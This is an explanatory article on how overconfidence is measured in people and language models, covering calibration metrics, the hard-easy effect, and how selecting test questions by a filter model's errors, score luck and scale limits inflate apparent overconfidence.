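# How the choice of difficult test questions affects measured overconfidence in people and AI models

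## Confidence, calibration and the hard-easy effect

A person taking a quiz can state how likely each of their answers is to be right. Psychologists call the person overconfident if those probabilities are higher on average than the share of answers that are right. Psychologists have found overconfidence in general-knowledge quizzes since the 1970s, and researchers now find it in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by much the same method. But the amount of overconfidence they measure depends on which questions are in the quiz, and psychologists still disagree about how much of it comes from the people and how much from the questions.

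When asked which of two cities lies farther north, someone with ordinary school geography will get most pairs right, such as Berlin and Rome. But when the pair is New York and Rome, people pick New York with some confidence because its winters are colder, although Rome is about a degree of latitude farther north. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) remarked in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that almost everyone gets this question wrong. They added that questions like this are likely to appear in a general-knowledge test, while questions like the one about Berlin and Rome are not.

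Suppose a quiz-taker answers a hundred such pairs, says "80% sure" every time and gets 80 right. This person's confidence matches their accuracy. An examiner then makes a new quiz from the 20 pairs the person missed, including New York and Rome. With the same knowledge as before, the person again says "80% sure" every time but gets nothing right. In *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, the philosopher Dorst (2020) generalizes the example. If a perfectly rational person's confidence matches the facts across a set of claims, removing the true claims will make the person look massively overconfident about the rest.

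Real quizzes are less one-sided than that. It takes some care to measure how one-sided they are and how much a given degree of one-sidedness affects the results.

### Measures of calibration

An item is one test question and its answer key, which is the answer the test counts as correct. The key may be wrong. Stated confidence is the probability a person or model assigns to their own answer being correct. The simplest measure of overconfidence is the overconfidence score, which is the mean stated confidence minus the proportion of correct answers. Someone who averages 80% confidence and gets 60% right has a score of +20 points. A negative score means underconfidence.

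A judge is calibrated if, for every level of confidence *p*, a share *p* of the answers given with that confidence is correct. A judge can be perfectly calibrated without knowing any of the answers, for example by guessing on coin tosses and always reporting 50% confidence. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, because a single answer given with 70% confidence is either right or wrong.

*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes the usual way to check calibration. The experimenter collects many answers, groups those with similar confidence (60% to 69%, say), and plots the proportion correct in each group against the group's mean confidence. The resulting calibration curve follows the diagonal for a calibrated judge and falls below it for an overconfident one. Weather forecasters come close to the diagonal. In the United States Weather Bureau's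 rain forecasts of 1967 and 1968, the average distance between forecast and outcome was only 3 points for the nearest time period.

That average distance is a calibration error. The version now common in AI research, expected calibration error, weights each group, or bin, by the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_m$ is the number in bin $m$, and $\text{acc}_m$ and $\text{conf}_m$ are the proportion correct and the mean confidence in that bin. The root-mean-square version squares the gaps between accuracy and confidence before averaging them, then takes the square root, which gives larger gaps more weight.

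Three quiz-takers, each with 20 answers, show how these measures can give different results. Quiz-taker C's pattern comes from Plous's textbook, *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

| | Less sure answers | Surer answers | Mean confidence | Correct | Overconfidence score | Expected calibration error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 at 60%, 5 right | 10 at 90%, 6 right | 75% | 55% | +20 | 20 | 22.4 |
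| B | 10 at 60%, 9 right | 10 at 90%, 10 right | 75% | 95% | −20 | 20 | 22.4 |
| C | 10 at 60%, 8 right | 10 at 100%, 8 right | 80% | 80% | 0 | 20 | 20 |

A's gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points in the lower bin (60% against 50%) and 30 in the upper (90% against 60%). Their plain average is 20, and the root-mean-square version is the square root of (10² + 30²)/2, or about 22.4. B's gaps are the same sizes in the opposite direction, and because both formulas use only the size of each gap, B gets the same two results. Calibration error therefore doesn't distinguish A's overconfidence from B's underconfidence. C is underconfident at 60% and overconfident at 100%, and the two cancel in the overconfidence score.

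Lichtenstein and colleagues complained in 1976 that no existing calibration measure distinguished overconfidence from underconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) reported a separate overconfidence score for the same reason in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. With the same bins, the overconfidence score can never be larger in size than the expected calibration error, which can never exceed the root-mean-square version. When accuracy is very low, a large calibration error must reflect overconfidence, because the underconfident gaps cannot add up to more than the proportion correct. With 10% correct and an expected calibration error of 70 points, for example, the overconfidence score must be at least +50.

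All of these numbers are unreliable on short tests. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a badly calibrated judge who says 20% where 35% would be right and 80% where 70% would be right. On a test of 100 items, this judge's chance of appearing perfectly calibrated could be as high as one half.

### Answer formats

Most of the human experiments use two-choice items, such as "Is absinthe a precious stone or a liqueur?" The quiz-taker picks an answer and then states a confidence between 50% and 100%, because anyone who thinks an answer is less than 50% likely should have picked the other one. In a variant, the experimenter names one of the two answers in advance and asks for its probability, from 0% to 100%. With four options, confidence in the chosen answer ranges from 25% to 100%. An open-ended item asks only "What is absinthe?", and confidence in the answer can be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

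The 50% floor on confidence matters a good deal for hard quizzes. On a two-choice quiz made only of questions like the one about New York and Rome, a person who got everything wrong but marked every answer as a pure guess would still have an overconfidence score of +50, the lowest the scale allows for someone with no correct answers. On an open-ended test the same person could have written 5%, so low accuracy does not force a high score in the same way.

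The simpler of the two common ways to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for one. Michael and colleagues instructed their models to give a number from 0 to 1, and to give one for every option on multiple-choice items. If the numbers for an item did not add up to 1, the researchers divided each by the total. They used the figure for the model's favored option as its confidence.

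Researchers can instead ask the model the same question many times and treat the share of replies giving an answer as its confidence in that answer. If 80 of 100 replies are "Rome", the model's confidence in Rome is 80%. This method does not depend on the model's ability to report on itself, but it takes many runs, and on open-ended items someone has to decide which differently worded replies mean the same thing. It may also measure something different from stated confidence, since a model can repeat one wrong answer a hundred times and still state 60% confidence when asked. Two overconfidence scores are therefore comparable only if the researchers obtained confidence in the same way.

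### The hard-easy effect

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published the best-known experiments on difficulty in 1977, which a review by Lichtenstein and colleagues had described the year before. They deliberately made two of the tasks nearly impossible. In one, people judged whether children in Europe or in Asia had made each of 12 drawings. According to Plous, they were right 53% of the time and 68% confident on average. In the other, people read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted which would rise and which would fall. They were right 47% of the time and 65% confident on average.

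A little knowledge improved calibration in another task, in which people judged whether a European or an American had written each of ten handwriting samples. People who had first studied ten labeled examples got 71% right and were much better calibrated than people who had studied the same examples without labels, who got 51% right.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff grouped general-knowledge questions by difficulty and quiz-takers by score. The lowest scorers were substantially overconfident on the hardest questions, while the highest scorers were substantially underconfident on the easiest. Across 16 of their experiments, the proportion of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, but mean confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The two were strongly correlated (.91), so people did notice that some tests were harder than others, but their confidence varied less than half as much as their accuracy.

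The hard-easy effect is the tendency for overconfidence to be greater on harder sets of items and to turn into underconfidence on easy ones. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) puts the crossover in the 1977 data at about 75% correct. Plous puts it nearer 80%.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff checked whether the pattern came from splitting one long mixed test into hard and easy items after the fact. They gave a separate test of 50 hard items to 48 people and one of 50 easy items to 45 others, and the curves were essentially the same as before. To see whether intelligence made a difference, they also tested graduate students, who did only slightly better than the usual volunteers on items matched for difficulty. Expertise did not seem to help people judge the limits of their knowledge either. Psychology students who got 76% right on both psychology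 and general knowledge questions were equally well calibrated on both.

The effect also occurs outside trivia. In a 1962 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, students and clinical psychologists read personality-test profiles and judged whether each belonged to a psychiatric or a medical patient. They were generally overconfident, but on the profiles classed as easy they were underconfident, with 87% correct and a mean confidence of 83%.

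### Three explanations

The pattern itself is hardly in dispute. What it reveals about the judge is, and there are three main candidates.

One explanation for the hard-easy effect is that people are biased when they judge their own answers. Juslin and colleagues list several biases that psychologists have proposed, including a selective search of memory for evidence that favors the chosen answer, too little thought, and a wish to think well of oneself. Any of these would produce overconfidence, but they explain less well why people are underconfident on easy questions. Juslin and colleagues ask, with some irony, whether people are supposed to switch from seeking confirming evidence to seeking disconfirming evidence once a task passes 75% correct.

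Another explanation for measured overconfidence is the choice of items. On this view, as Koriat (2017) describes it, researchers oversample almanac questions that are difficult or misleading. An item is misleading when usually reliable knowledge points to the wrong answer. For example, New York's cold winters suggest that it is farther north than it is. A quiz with too many misleading items is a selected set, whereas a representative set is drawn at random from a defined population of questions, such as comparisons between all pairs of large cities.

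The 1977 experiments are open to this suspicion, since the experimenters chose the drawings and stock charts for their extreme difficulty and picked handwriting samples that were hard to judge. They were aware of the general danger, and Lichtenstein and colleagues warned that a short quiz might happen to contain mostly "deceptive" items (are potatoes native to Ireland or Bolivia?), on which perfect calibration is impossible. They recommended using a large number of items, which protects well against a chance excess of deceptive ones but not against a quiz writer who consistently prefers surprising questions.

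The remaining possible explanation is that the effect is a statistical artifact. People convert their feeling of certainty into a number slightly differently each time, and the scale has ends. Someone who should say 100% can only err downward, and someone who should say 50% on a two-choice question can only err upward. These errors lower stated confidence on easy sets and raise it on hard ones, even if nobody's underlying judgment is biased.

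More than one of these explanations can be true, so the useful question is how much each contributes. This question now has practical importance for AI. Michael and colleagues found a hard-easy effect in language models too, and some AI tests select for difficulty deliberately, whereas the old quizzes did so only through habit or taste. The builders of these AI tests tried candidate questions on existing models and kept those that the models answered wrongly. This is called adversarial selection, and the models used to choose the questions are called filter models. A later model may state high confidence on such a test and get most of the answers wrong. Some of that gap may be overconfidence that would appear on any fair sample of questions, and some may come from how the questions were chosen, as in the New York and Rome example. We cannot determine the proportions from the overconfidence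 score on that test alone.

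## What choosing questions by their errors does to a calibrated judge

If we know how strongly a test maker favored questions that a perfectly calibrated judge gets wrong, we can calculate how overconfident that judge would look on the test. The calculation needs only Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information.

### The selection formula

Suppose a calibrated judge answers 1,000 items with 90% confidence and gets 900 right and 100 wrong. A test maker then keeps all 100 of the wrong ones but only a quarter, or 225, of the 900 right ones. On the resulting test, the judge still gives 90% confidence for every item but gets only 225 out of 325 right, or 69%.

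More generally, let $c$ be the judge's confidence, which for a calibrated judge is also its chance of being right. Let $k_1$ be the chance that the test maker keeps an item the judge gets right, and $k_0$ the chance of keeping one it gets wrong. Among the items on the finished test,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c\,k_1}{c\,k_1 + (1-c)\,k_0}$$

The formula is easier to use in odds, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

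$$\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}} = \frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{k_1}{k_0}$$

The last fraction, $k_1/k_0$, is the retention ratio. Selection multiplies the judge's odds of being right by this ratio at every level of confidence. On a log-odds scale, this shifts the whole calibration curve by $\log(k_1/k_0)$. A ratio of 1 leaves the curve unchanged, while a ratio above 1, which occurs when the test maker prefers items the judge gets right, makes a calibrated judge look underconfident.

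This is how often a calibrated judge is right at several retention ratios:

| Stated confidence | Ratio 1 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.1 | Ratio 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 20% | 9% | 0% |
| 70% | 70% | 54% | 37% | 19% | 0% |
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 29% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 69% | 47% | 0% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% | 91% | 0% |

The ratio of 0 is Dorst's case, in which the tester drops every item the judge gets right.

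Short of that limit, the gap between confidence and accuracy depends on how confident the judge is. At a retention ratio of 0.25, the gap is 33 percentage points at 70% confidence, 21 points at 90% and only 3 points at 99%. For a retention ratio $r$, the gap is widest at a confidence of $1/(1+\sqrt{r})$, where it is $(1-\sqrt{r})/(1+\sqrt{r})$. This maximum is a third when $r = 0.25$, so a calibrated judge's overconfidence score on such a test cannot exceed about 33 points. Moderate selection is therefore a poor explanation for a judge who is 99% sure and often wrong.

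Selection also lowers the judge's mean confidence slightly. Suppose the pool contains a further 1,000 items that the judge answers with 60% confidence, getting 600 right. The same selection leaves 150 right answers and 400 wrong ones. Across both groups, the judge's mean confidence falls from 75% to 71%, while its accuracy falls from 75% to 43%. The confidence of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's quiz-takers also changed less than their accuracy, but the judge in this example has no bias.

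### The same problem in medical statistics

Epidemiologists have dealt with this problem in studying rare diseases. A random sample of the population contains very few people with a rare disease, so researchers often run case-control studies, in which they recruit patients ("cases") and healthy people ("controls") separately, in roughly equal numbers. The sampling then depends on the outcome, and the share of sick people in every risk group is far higher than in the population. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can still get valid odds ratios by analyzing the data as if they had followed an ordinary sample forward in time. The method works for logistic regression, a model in which each risk factor adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of disease.

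Fithian and Hastie (2013), in *Local case-control sampling*, use Bayes' rule to derive the shift of $\log(k_1/k_0)$ given above. They illustrate it with an invented study of oatmeal and a rare disease. Sampling equal numbers of cases and controls raises one group's log-odds from −5 to −1.2, so its apparent risk rises from 0.7% to 24%. Every other group's log-odds rise by the same 3.8. In a test built from a judge's errors, wrong answers correspond to cases and right answers to controls.

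According to the textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), researchers with case-control data can estimate the slopes of a logistic model, but not its intercept, or overall level, unless they know the sampling rates. Similarly, a selected test measures the slope of a calibration curve, which is how steeply accuracy rises with confidence on the log-odds scale. But the curve's level depends on the retention ratio, which cannot be calculated from the test results alone. For example, a judge who always overstates the odds fourfold will produce the same curve on a representative set as a calibrated judge produces on a test with a retention ratio of 0.25.

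Machine-learning researchers call this problem label shift, or prior probability shift. A program trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy people will overestimate the risk when doctors use it on the general public. In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker correct for this by multiplying the program's probability for each class by the ratio of that class's new share to its old one, then rescaling so that the probabilities add to 1. This is the selection formula with class shares in place of retention rates. In one test, they trained a neural network on two equally common classes and applied it where one class made up 10% of cases. The correction raised its accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%.

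Even an excellent judge can become miscalibrated when questions are chosen by their errors. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) points out that even the best possible classifier, which is calibrated on the original data, needs a correction once the class shares change. A quiz-taker who knew that the retention ratio was 0.25 could make the same correction by saying 69% wherever they would otherwise have said 90%. But test makers do not normally announce a retention ratio, and a judge who does not know about the selection has no reason to expect a problem. Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a forecaster whose probabilities are coherent expects to be well calibrated.

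### Visible difficulty, hidden traps and bad luck

Test makers can end up with hard items in several ways, some of which leave a calibrated judge calibrated, so a low score does not by itself mean that the retention ratio was below 1.

Suppose the test maker prefers items that the judge can see are hard, such as questions about obscure villages. The judge answers these with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. From the pool of 2,000 items above, the test maker keeps all 1,000 of the 60% items and a random tenth of the 90% items. The judge's accuracy and mean confidence both fall from 75% to 63%. At each level of confidence, the test maker was as likely to keep a right answer as a wrong one, so the retention ratio is 1 throughout. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes the machine learning equivalent, covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each outcome for a given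 input does not.

This protection depends on the judge adjusting its confidence to the visible difficulty. A judge might say "75%" for every item but be right on 90% of large cities and 60% of villages. It is calibrated on an even mix of the two, but overconfident by 15 points on a test about villages. The villages were easy to recognize, but the judge did not lower its confidence for them, so their difficulty affected its calibration just as hidden difficulty would.

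Misleading items are the clearest case of hidden difficulty. A quiz-taker can't tell from the pair New York and Rome that climate is a bad guide this time. If the test maker favors such pairs, the retention ratio is below 1 and the formula applies in full. The quiz-taker will also make the same mistake if asked again next week, because the item itself causes the error.

*Being Rational and Being Wrong* (Dorst, 2023) gives an example with real people. Dorst gave 200 US residents 20 random pairs each from the country's 20 most populous cities and asked which city in each pair had more people. Across all the pairs, participants were 79.8% confident and 68.0% correct. Dorst then separated the pairs that participants got right less than 75% of the time. On these hard pairs, which included San Jose and Seattle (San Jose is larger), they were 75.1% confident and only 45.2% correct.

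These figures imply that the hard pairs contained about 34% of all the right answers and 88% of all the wrong ones, for an overall retention ratio of about 0.39. Sorting the pairs by their errors widened the gap between confidence and accuracy from 12 points to 30 and brought accuracy below the 50% that people would get by guessing. Many of the hard pairs must have been misleading, because people who knew nothing would still be right about half the time, however confident they were.

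Selecting questions by chance errors has a different effect. A language model may answer the same question differently when asked again, so it may get a question wrong on one attempt and right on the next. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 items correctly, independently each time, and states 90% confidence. The test maker asks each question four times and keeps the item if at least one answer is wrong. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar rule for OpenAI's SimpleQA test. An item with a chance $p$ of a correct answer is kept with probability $1-p^4$, which is 34% at $p = 0.9$. When the model answers the 344 remaining items again, it still gets 90% of them right, because the chance errors that got them selected don't affect its new answers.

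It does carry over if the test maker scores the same answers that decided which items to keep. Of the four original answers to each surviving item, only 71% are right on average. Dorst's 2023 paper gives a purer example, in which an imaginary expert called Bianca can read any coin's exact bias from its markings. Dorst simulated many sets of tosses of coins with biases between 50% and 100%. In sets where 75% of her guesses were right, her average confidence was 75%, but in sets where only 60% were right, it was still 72.7%. Some of those sets contained more weakly biased coins, which Bianca could see and allow for. In others, more coins than usual had landed against their bias, which she couldn't have known.

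Real filters catch both stable errors and chance errors, and the proportion of each matters a great deal. Each row below describes 1,000 items that a model answers with 90% confidence and gets 90% right overall. The test maker applies the same four-answer rule in every row.

| What the pool contains | Items kept | Right on a fresh answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, each with a 90% chance of a right answer | 344 | 90% |
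| 800 items always right, 200 right half the time | 188 | 50% |
| 900 items always right, 100 always wrong | 100 | 0% |

The retention ratio therefore depends on both the filtering rule and how consistently the model fails on the same items. For a pool with varying $p$, the accuracy on fresh answers is the average of $p(1-p^4)$ divided by the average of $1-p^4$. A researcher could estimate both averages by asking the model each question in the pool many times.

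### When another model chose the items

Researchers often test AI models on questions that were filtered before those models existed. The formula still applies to a later model, but the retention ratio then depends on how much that model's errors overlap with those of the model used to filter the questions.

Suppose the test maker keeps an item only if the filter model gets it wrong. Let $e_f$ be the filter model's error rate and $e_j$ the later model's, both measured on items that the later model answers with the same confidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which two models fail together:

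$$J = e_f e_j + \rho\sqrt{e_f(1-e_f)}\sqrt{e_j(1-e_j)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if they fail independently. Of the items the later model gets wrong, the test maker keeps a share $k_0 = J/e_j$. Of those it gets right, the share is $k_1 = (e_f - J)/(1-e_j)$. Putting these into the selection formula gives

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{J}{e_f} = 1 - e_j - \rho\sqrt{e_j(1-e_j)}\sqrt{\frac{1-e_f}{e_f}}$$

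A calibrated later model gets 10% of the items it answers with 90% confidence wrong, so $e_j = 0.1$. If a filter model gets 20% of the same items wrong ($e_f = 0.2$) and the two models' errors are independent, the later model still gets 90% right on the selected test. With a correlation of 0.2 it gets 78%, and with 0.4 it gets 66%. It cannot do worse than 50%, because it makes only half as many errors as the filter model. In general, its accuracy is at least $1 - e_j/e_f$. If the filter model had failed on half of the items, this minimum would be 80%. An old, weak filter model therefore has little effect on the measured calibration of a much better successor.

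Measured correlations between models' errors are well above zero. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine companies and found an average correlation of 0.38 on a hard multiple-choice test and 0.46 on a mix of easier ones. Both figures were somewhat higher for models from the same company. Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 when pairs of open-weight models judged false claims.

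The formula requires the correlation among items that the later model answers with equal confidence. These published figures pool items of all kinds, so they should not be used in it directly. Two models will often both fail on an obviously hard item, which raises the pooled correlation even though the later model may have given that item low confidence. The correlation at a fixed level of confidence is probably lower, by an amount that depends on how well the model's confidence follows difficulty.

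Other studies also suggest that models share errors for reasons beyond chance. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when different companies built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. These figures measure which wrong answer the models gave, so they can't be used as the $\rho$ in the formula. But accidental failures would not coincide this often, which suggests that many questions mislead multiple models.

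Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect on accuracy directly, using much older models. They filtered four existing tests with each of 18 models and scored all the models on the questions that remained. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models got 80% to 90% right before filtering, but none got more than 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Models built on the same base model as the filter lost the most. Stronger filter models generally led to lower scores, although on three of the four tests the weakest models did slightly better as the filter model got stronger.

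Some test makers keep only questions that several filter models all fail. Chen proved that with three or more models, the pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail together. In a pool of 67 models, every model failed on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, whereas a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Requiring every filter model to fail can therefore select more universally hard questions than the pairwise correlations suggest, and it will also select questions whose answer keys are wrong.

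### Working backward from an observed gap

The formula also runs in reverse. If a judge states confidence $c$ and gets a share $a$ right, the retention ratio that would explain the whole gap is

$$\frac{k_1}{k_0} = \frac{a/(1-a)}{c/(1-c)}$$

A model that is 90% confident and 60% correct on a test could be perfectly calibrated on the original pool of questions. It would get 9 questions right for each one wrong in the pool, compared with 1.5 on the test, so the test maker would have to keep the questions it got wrong six times as often as those it got right. At 99% confidence and 60% accuracy, the test maker would have to keep them 66 times as often.

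Some retention ratio will explain any gap in which accuracy is below confidence, so finding one doesn't show that selection caused the gap. The ratio is useful when it can be compared with something else, such as the share of candidate items that the test maker discarded. Of 1,000 items answered with 90% confidence, a calibrated model gets 100 wrong. If wrong answers make up 40% of the finished test, the test can contain at most 250 of the 1,000 items, even if it includes all 100 wrong ones. In general, the test maker can have kept at most $(1-c)/(1-a)$ of the candidates, where $c$ is the model's confidence and $a$ is its accuracy on the finished test. If records show that the test maker kept half of the items at that level of confidence, selection cannot explain the whole gap. This check is limited because question writers reject many ideas before writing anything down, and the records will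 not include those.

We can also compare accuracy across levels of confidence. If selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 0.17, a calibrated model should get 60% right where it was 90% confident and 28% right where it was 70% confident. If the model instead gets 60% right at both levels, the ratio would have to be 0.17 at the first and 0.64 at the second. Either the model is miscalibrated or the selection was more complicated than a single ratio can describe.

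When only the overall score is available, the widest possible gap limits the retention ratio. A calibrated judge can have an overconfidence score of $G$, written as a fraction, only if the retention ratio is at most $\left((1-G)/(1+G)\right)^2$. For a score of 60 points, this limit is one sixteenth.

### Assumptions

The formula assumes that the judge is calibrated on the pool of candidate items. If the judge is miscalibrated on that pool, its own error and the effect of selection add up on the log-odds scale. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) makes this point about medical predictions. When the share of sick people changes, the error in log-odds stays the same, although the error in percentage points may grow or shrink.

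Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to answers that are right 80% of the time in the pool, and the retention ratio is 0.25. On the selected test, 50% of its answers are right, which leaves a gap of 40 points. If we count the model's own error first, it accounts for 10 points and selection for 30. If we count selection first, it accounts for 21 points, because selection alone would lower a calibrated model's accuracy from 90% to 69%, and the model's own error accounts for the other 19. The split in percentage points depends on the order, but in log-odds the model's own error is 37% of the total either way.

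The pool also needs to be defined, because a retention ratio compares the finished test with a larger population of questions, and a judge can be calibrated on one population but not on another. If the test maker drew candidates from a pool already full of trick questions, the ratio reflects only the selection that came afterwards.

The most important assumption is that, among questions the judge gets wrong and among those it gets right, whether a question is kept does not depend on the judge's confidence. The test maker may prefer questions the judge gets wrong, but must not prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant ones. Saerens and colleagues state the same condition for their correction: the selection may use only the class labels and not the measurements. Researchers can check whether the judge's wrong answers have the same distribution of confidence on the selected test as in the pool,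 and whether its right answers do too, as they should if the condition holds.

If the condition fails, the retention ratio varies along the curve, and each level of confidence shifts by a different amount. Fithian and Hastie designed their own sampling method to break the condition. They keep an observation with a probability equal to the distance between the outcome and an earlier model's prediction, so surprising outcomes are kept most often. A test maker who applied this rule to a judge's confidence would keep 90% of the wrong answers given with 90% confidence and 10% of the right ones. If the judge were perfectly calibrated, 90 of each would remain from 1,000 items. At 60% confidence, the rule would keep 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones, leaving 240 of each. The judge would be right half the time at every level of confidence, so its confidence would appear unrelated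 to its accuracy. A quiz writer who looks for surprising facts may be doing something similar, in which case even the slope of the calibration curve is no longer evidence about the judge.

The formula also assumes that the answer key is correct. If an item's key is wrong, a judge's confident right answer is scored as a confident error, and a filter that selects for errors will keep the item. If 2% of the candidate items have wrong keys and the test maker keeps a tenth of the candidates, including all the items with wrong keys, then those items make up 20% of the finished test.

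## How noise and scale limits produce a hard-easy effect without bias

Favoring questions that a judge gets wrong can produce a hard-easy effect, but the effect can also appear when questions are drawn at random and the judge has no bias. Luck in the scores, noise in the judge's stated numbers and the limits of the answer scale can each produce it, for mostly arithmetic reasons.

### The arithmetic of the slope

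Suppose someone takes many tests. For each test, let $A$ be the proportion correct and $C$ the mean confidence, and fit a straight line that predicts $C$ from $A$. The slope of this line, $b$, is the number of points by which confidence rises when accuracy rises by one point. The slope for the overconfidence score, $C-A$, follows directly:

$$\frac{\text{cov}(A,\,C-A)}{\text{var}(A)} = \frac{\text{cov}(A,C)}{\text{var}(A)} - 1 = b - 1$$

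A hard-easy effect is a negative slope of overconfidence (confidence minus accuracy) against accuracy, so it appears whenever confidence rises by less than one point for each point of accuracy. If confidence rises by 0.4 points, for example, overconfidence falls by 0.6. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 16 experiments showed roughly this pattern, judging from the ranges of confidence and accuracy and the correlation of .91 between them.

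In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) states that the effect appears if and only if the standard deviation of mean confidence, multiplied by its correlation with accuracy, is smaller than the standard deviation of accuracy. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the effect must appear whenever mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. Someone whose confidence is unrelated to the questions, such as Merkle's example of the occasional student who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, has a $b$ of 0 and the steepest slope of all these cases, −1.

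### The ends of the scale

A hypothetical judge takes two-choice tests with a perfectly calibrated inner sense of certainty. The confidence the judge reports is 10 points too high half the time and 10 points too low the other half, except that it must stay between 50% and 100%. Each row below describes a test on which the judge feels equally certain of every answer.

| Inner confidence | Stated figures | Mean stated | Correct | Overconfidence score |
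|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% or 60% | 55% | 50% | +5 |
| 75% | 65% or 85% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 100% | 90% or 100% | 95% | 100% | −5 |

The score falls by 10 points as accuracy rises by 50, a slope of −0.2, and changes sign at 75% correct. Differences between people in how they use the numbers have the same effect as one person's carelessness.

Juslin and colleagues estimated the size of this noise by fitting a one-parameter model to almost 40,000 answers from their own laboratory. The best fit had a variance of .02, or a standard deviation of about 14 points. They then held the noise constant and varied item difficulty. The model predicted a slope of −0.22, with an overconfidence score of +6 points when 50% of answers were correct and −6 when 100% were correct. A simple formula gives nearly the same result. For bell-shaped noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, cutting off the errors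 at one end of the scale moves the mean by $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, which is 5.6 points when $\sigma$ is 14.

This contribution is real but limited, because a slope of −0.22 is little more than a third of the roughly −0.6 in the 1977 experiments.

### Luck in the score

The usual plot of the hard-easy effect shows accuracy on the horizontal axis and confidence minus accuracy on the vertical axis. A lucky score therefore moves a point right and down by the same amount. Juslin and colleagues call this linear dependency and illustrate it with four invented cases, which could be people or topics.

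| Case | Long-run accuracy | Luck on this test | Observed accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | +5 | 80% | 75% | −5 |
| 2 | 75% | −5 | 70% | 75% | +5 |
| 3 | 75% | +5 | 80% | 75% | −5 |
| 4 | 75% | −5 | 70% | 75% | +5 |

All four are calibrated in the long run and state their confidence without error. Yet the correlation between accuracy and overconfidence is −1, the slope is −1, and overconfidence changes to underconfidence at 75% correct. If mean confidence also contained independent error, the correlation would be weaker but still negative.

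Luck of this size is common. On a 50-item test, someone with a 75% chance of getting each item right will typically score about 6 percentage points above or below 75%. Mean confidence varies less, because each answer is scored as either 0 or 100 for accuracy, while each confidence rating falls between 50 and 100. The selection of items adds more luck, since a quiz can happen to include too many misleading questions.

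Bianca, the imaginary coin expert in Dorst's 2023 paper, is a flawless judge but still shows a strong hard-easy effect. Her confidence averaged 72.7% in sets where she got 60% right and 77% in sets where she got 90% right. Her confidence rose about 4 points while her accuracy rose 30, so $b$ is about 0.14 and the overconfidence slope is about −0.86.

We can also calculate this slope without simulation. Let $t$ be the chance that a calibrated judge gets an item right and $\mu$ the average of $t$ in the pool. If every test is a random draw from that one pool,

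$$b = \frac{\text{var}(t)}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

For coins with biases of 50%, 60% and so on up to 100%, this formula gives 0.16 and closely reproduces Dorst's two averages. Test length does not appear in the formula. Longer tests bring the scores closer to 75%, but the points still lie along the same steep line.

Longer tests reduce the effect of luck when the tests differ in real difficulty. Suppose a calibrated judge takes tests whose true difficulty varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. Luck produces a slope of about −0.23 with 50 items per test and about −0.02 with 1,000. Researchers can also remove this effect by measuring difficulty on one half of the items and overconfidence on the other half.

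Neither remedy works if the luck is shared between items. In another of Dorst's examples, an urn holds 60 double-headed coins and 40 double-tailed ones. Someone draws a single coin and tosses it ten times. The rational confidence in heads is 60% for every toss, but either all ten tosses will land heads or none will. Neither adding tosses nor splitting them into halves would bring the result closer to 60%, because every toss uses the same coin. Similarly, an outdated geography textbook can mislead a student about many cities at once.

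### Regression

In the early 1990s, psychologists had findings that seemed to conflict. People's stated probabilities were usually too cautious in experiments on how they revise their opinions, but usually too extreme in calibration experiments. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, traced much of the conflict to a difference in method. Researchers studying opinion revision averaged the stated probabilities for events with a given objective probability, while calibration researchers grouped events by stated probability and counted how many occurred. If the stated probabilities contain random error, the same data can show both patterns.

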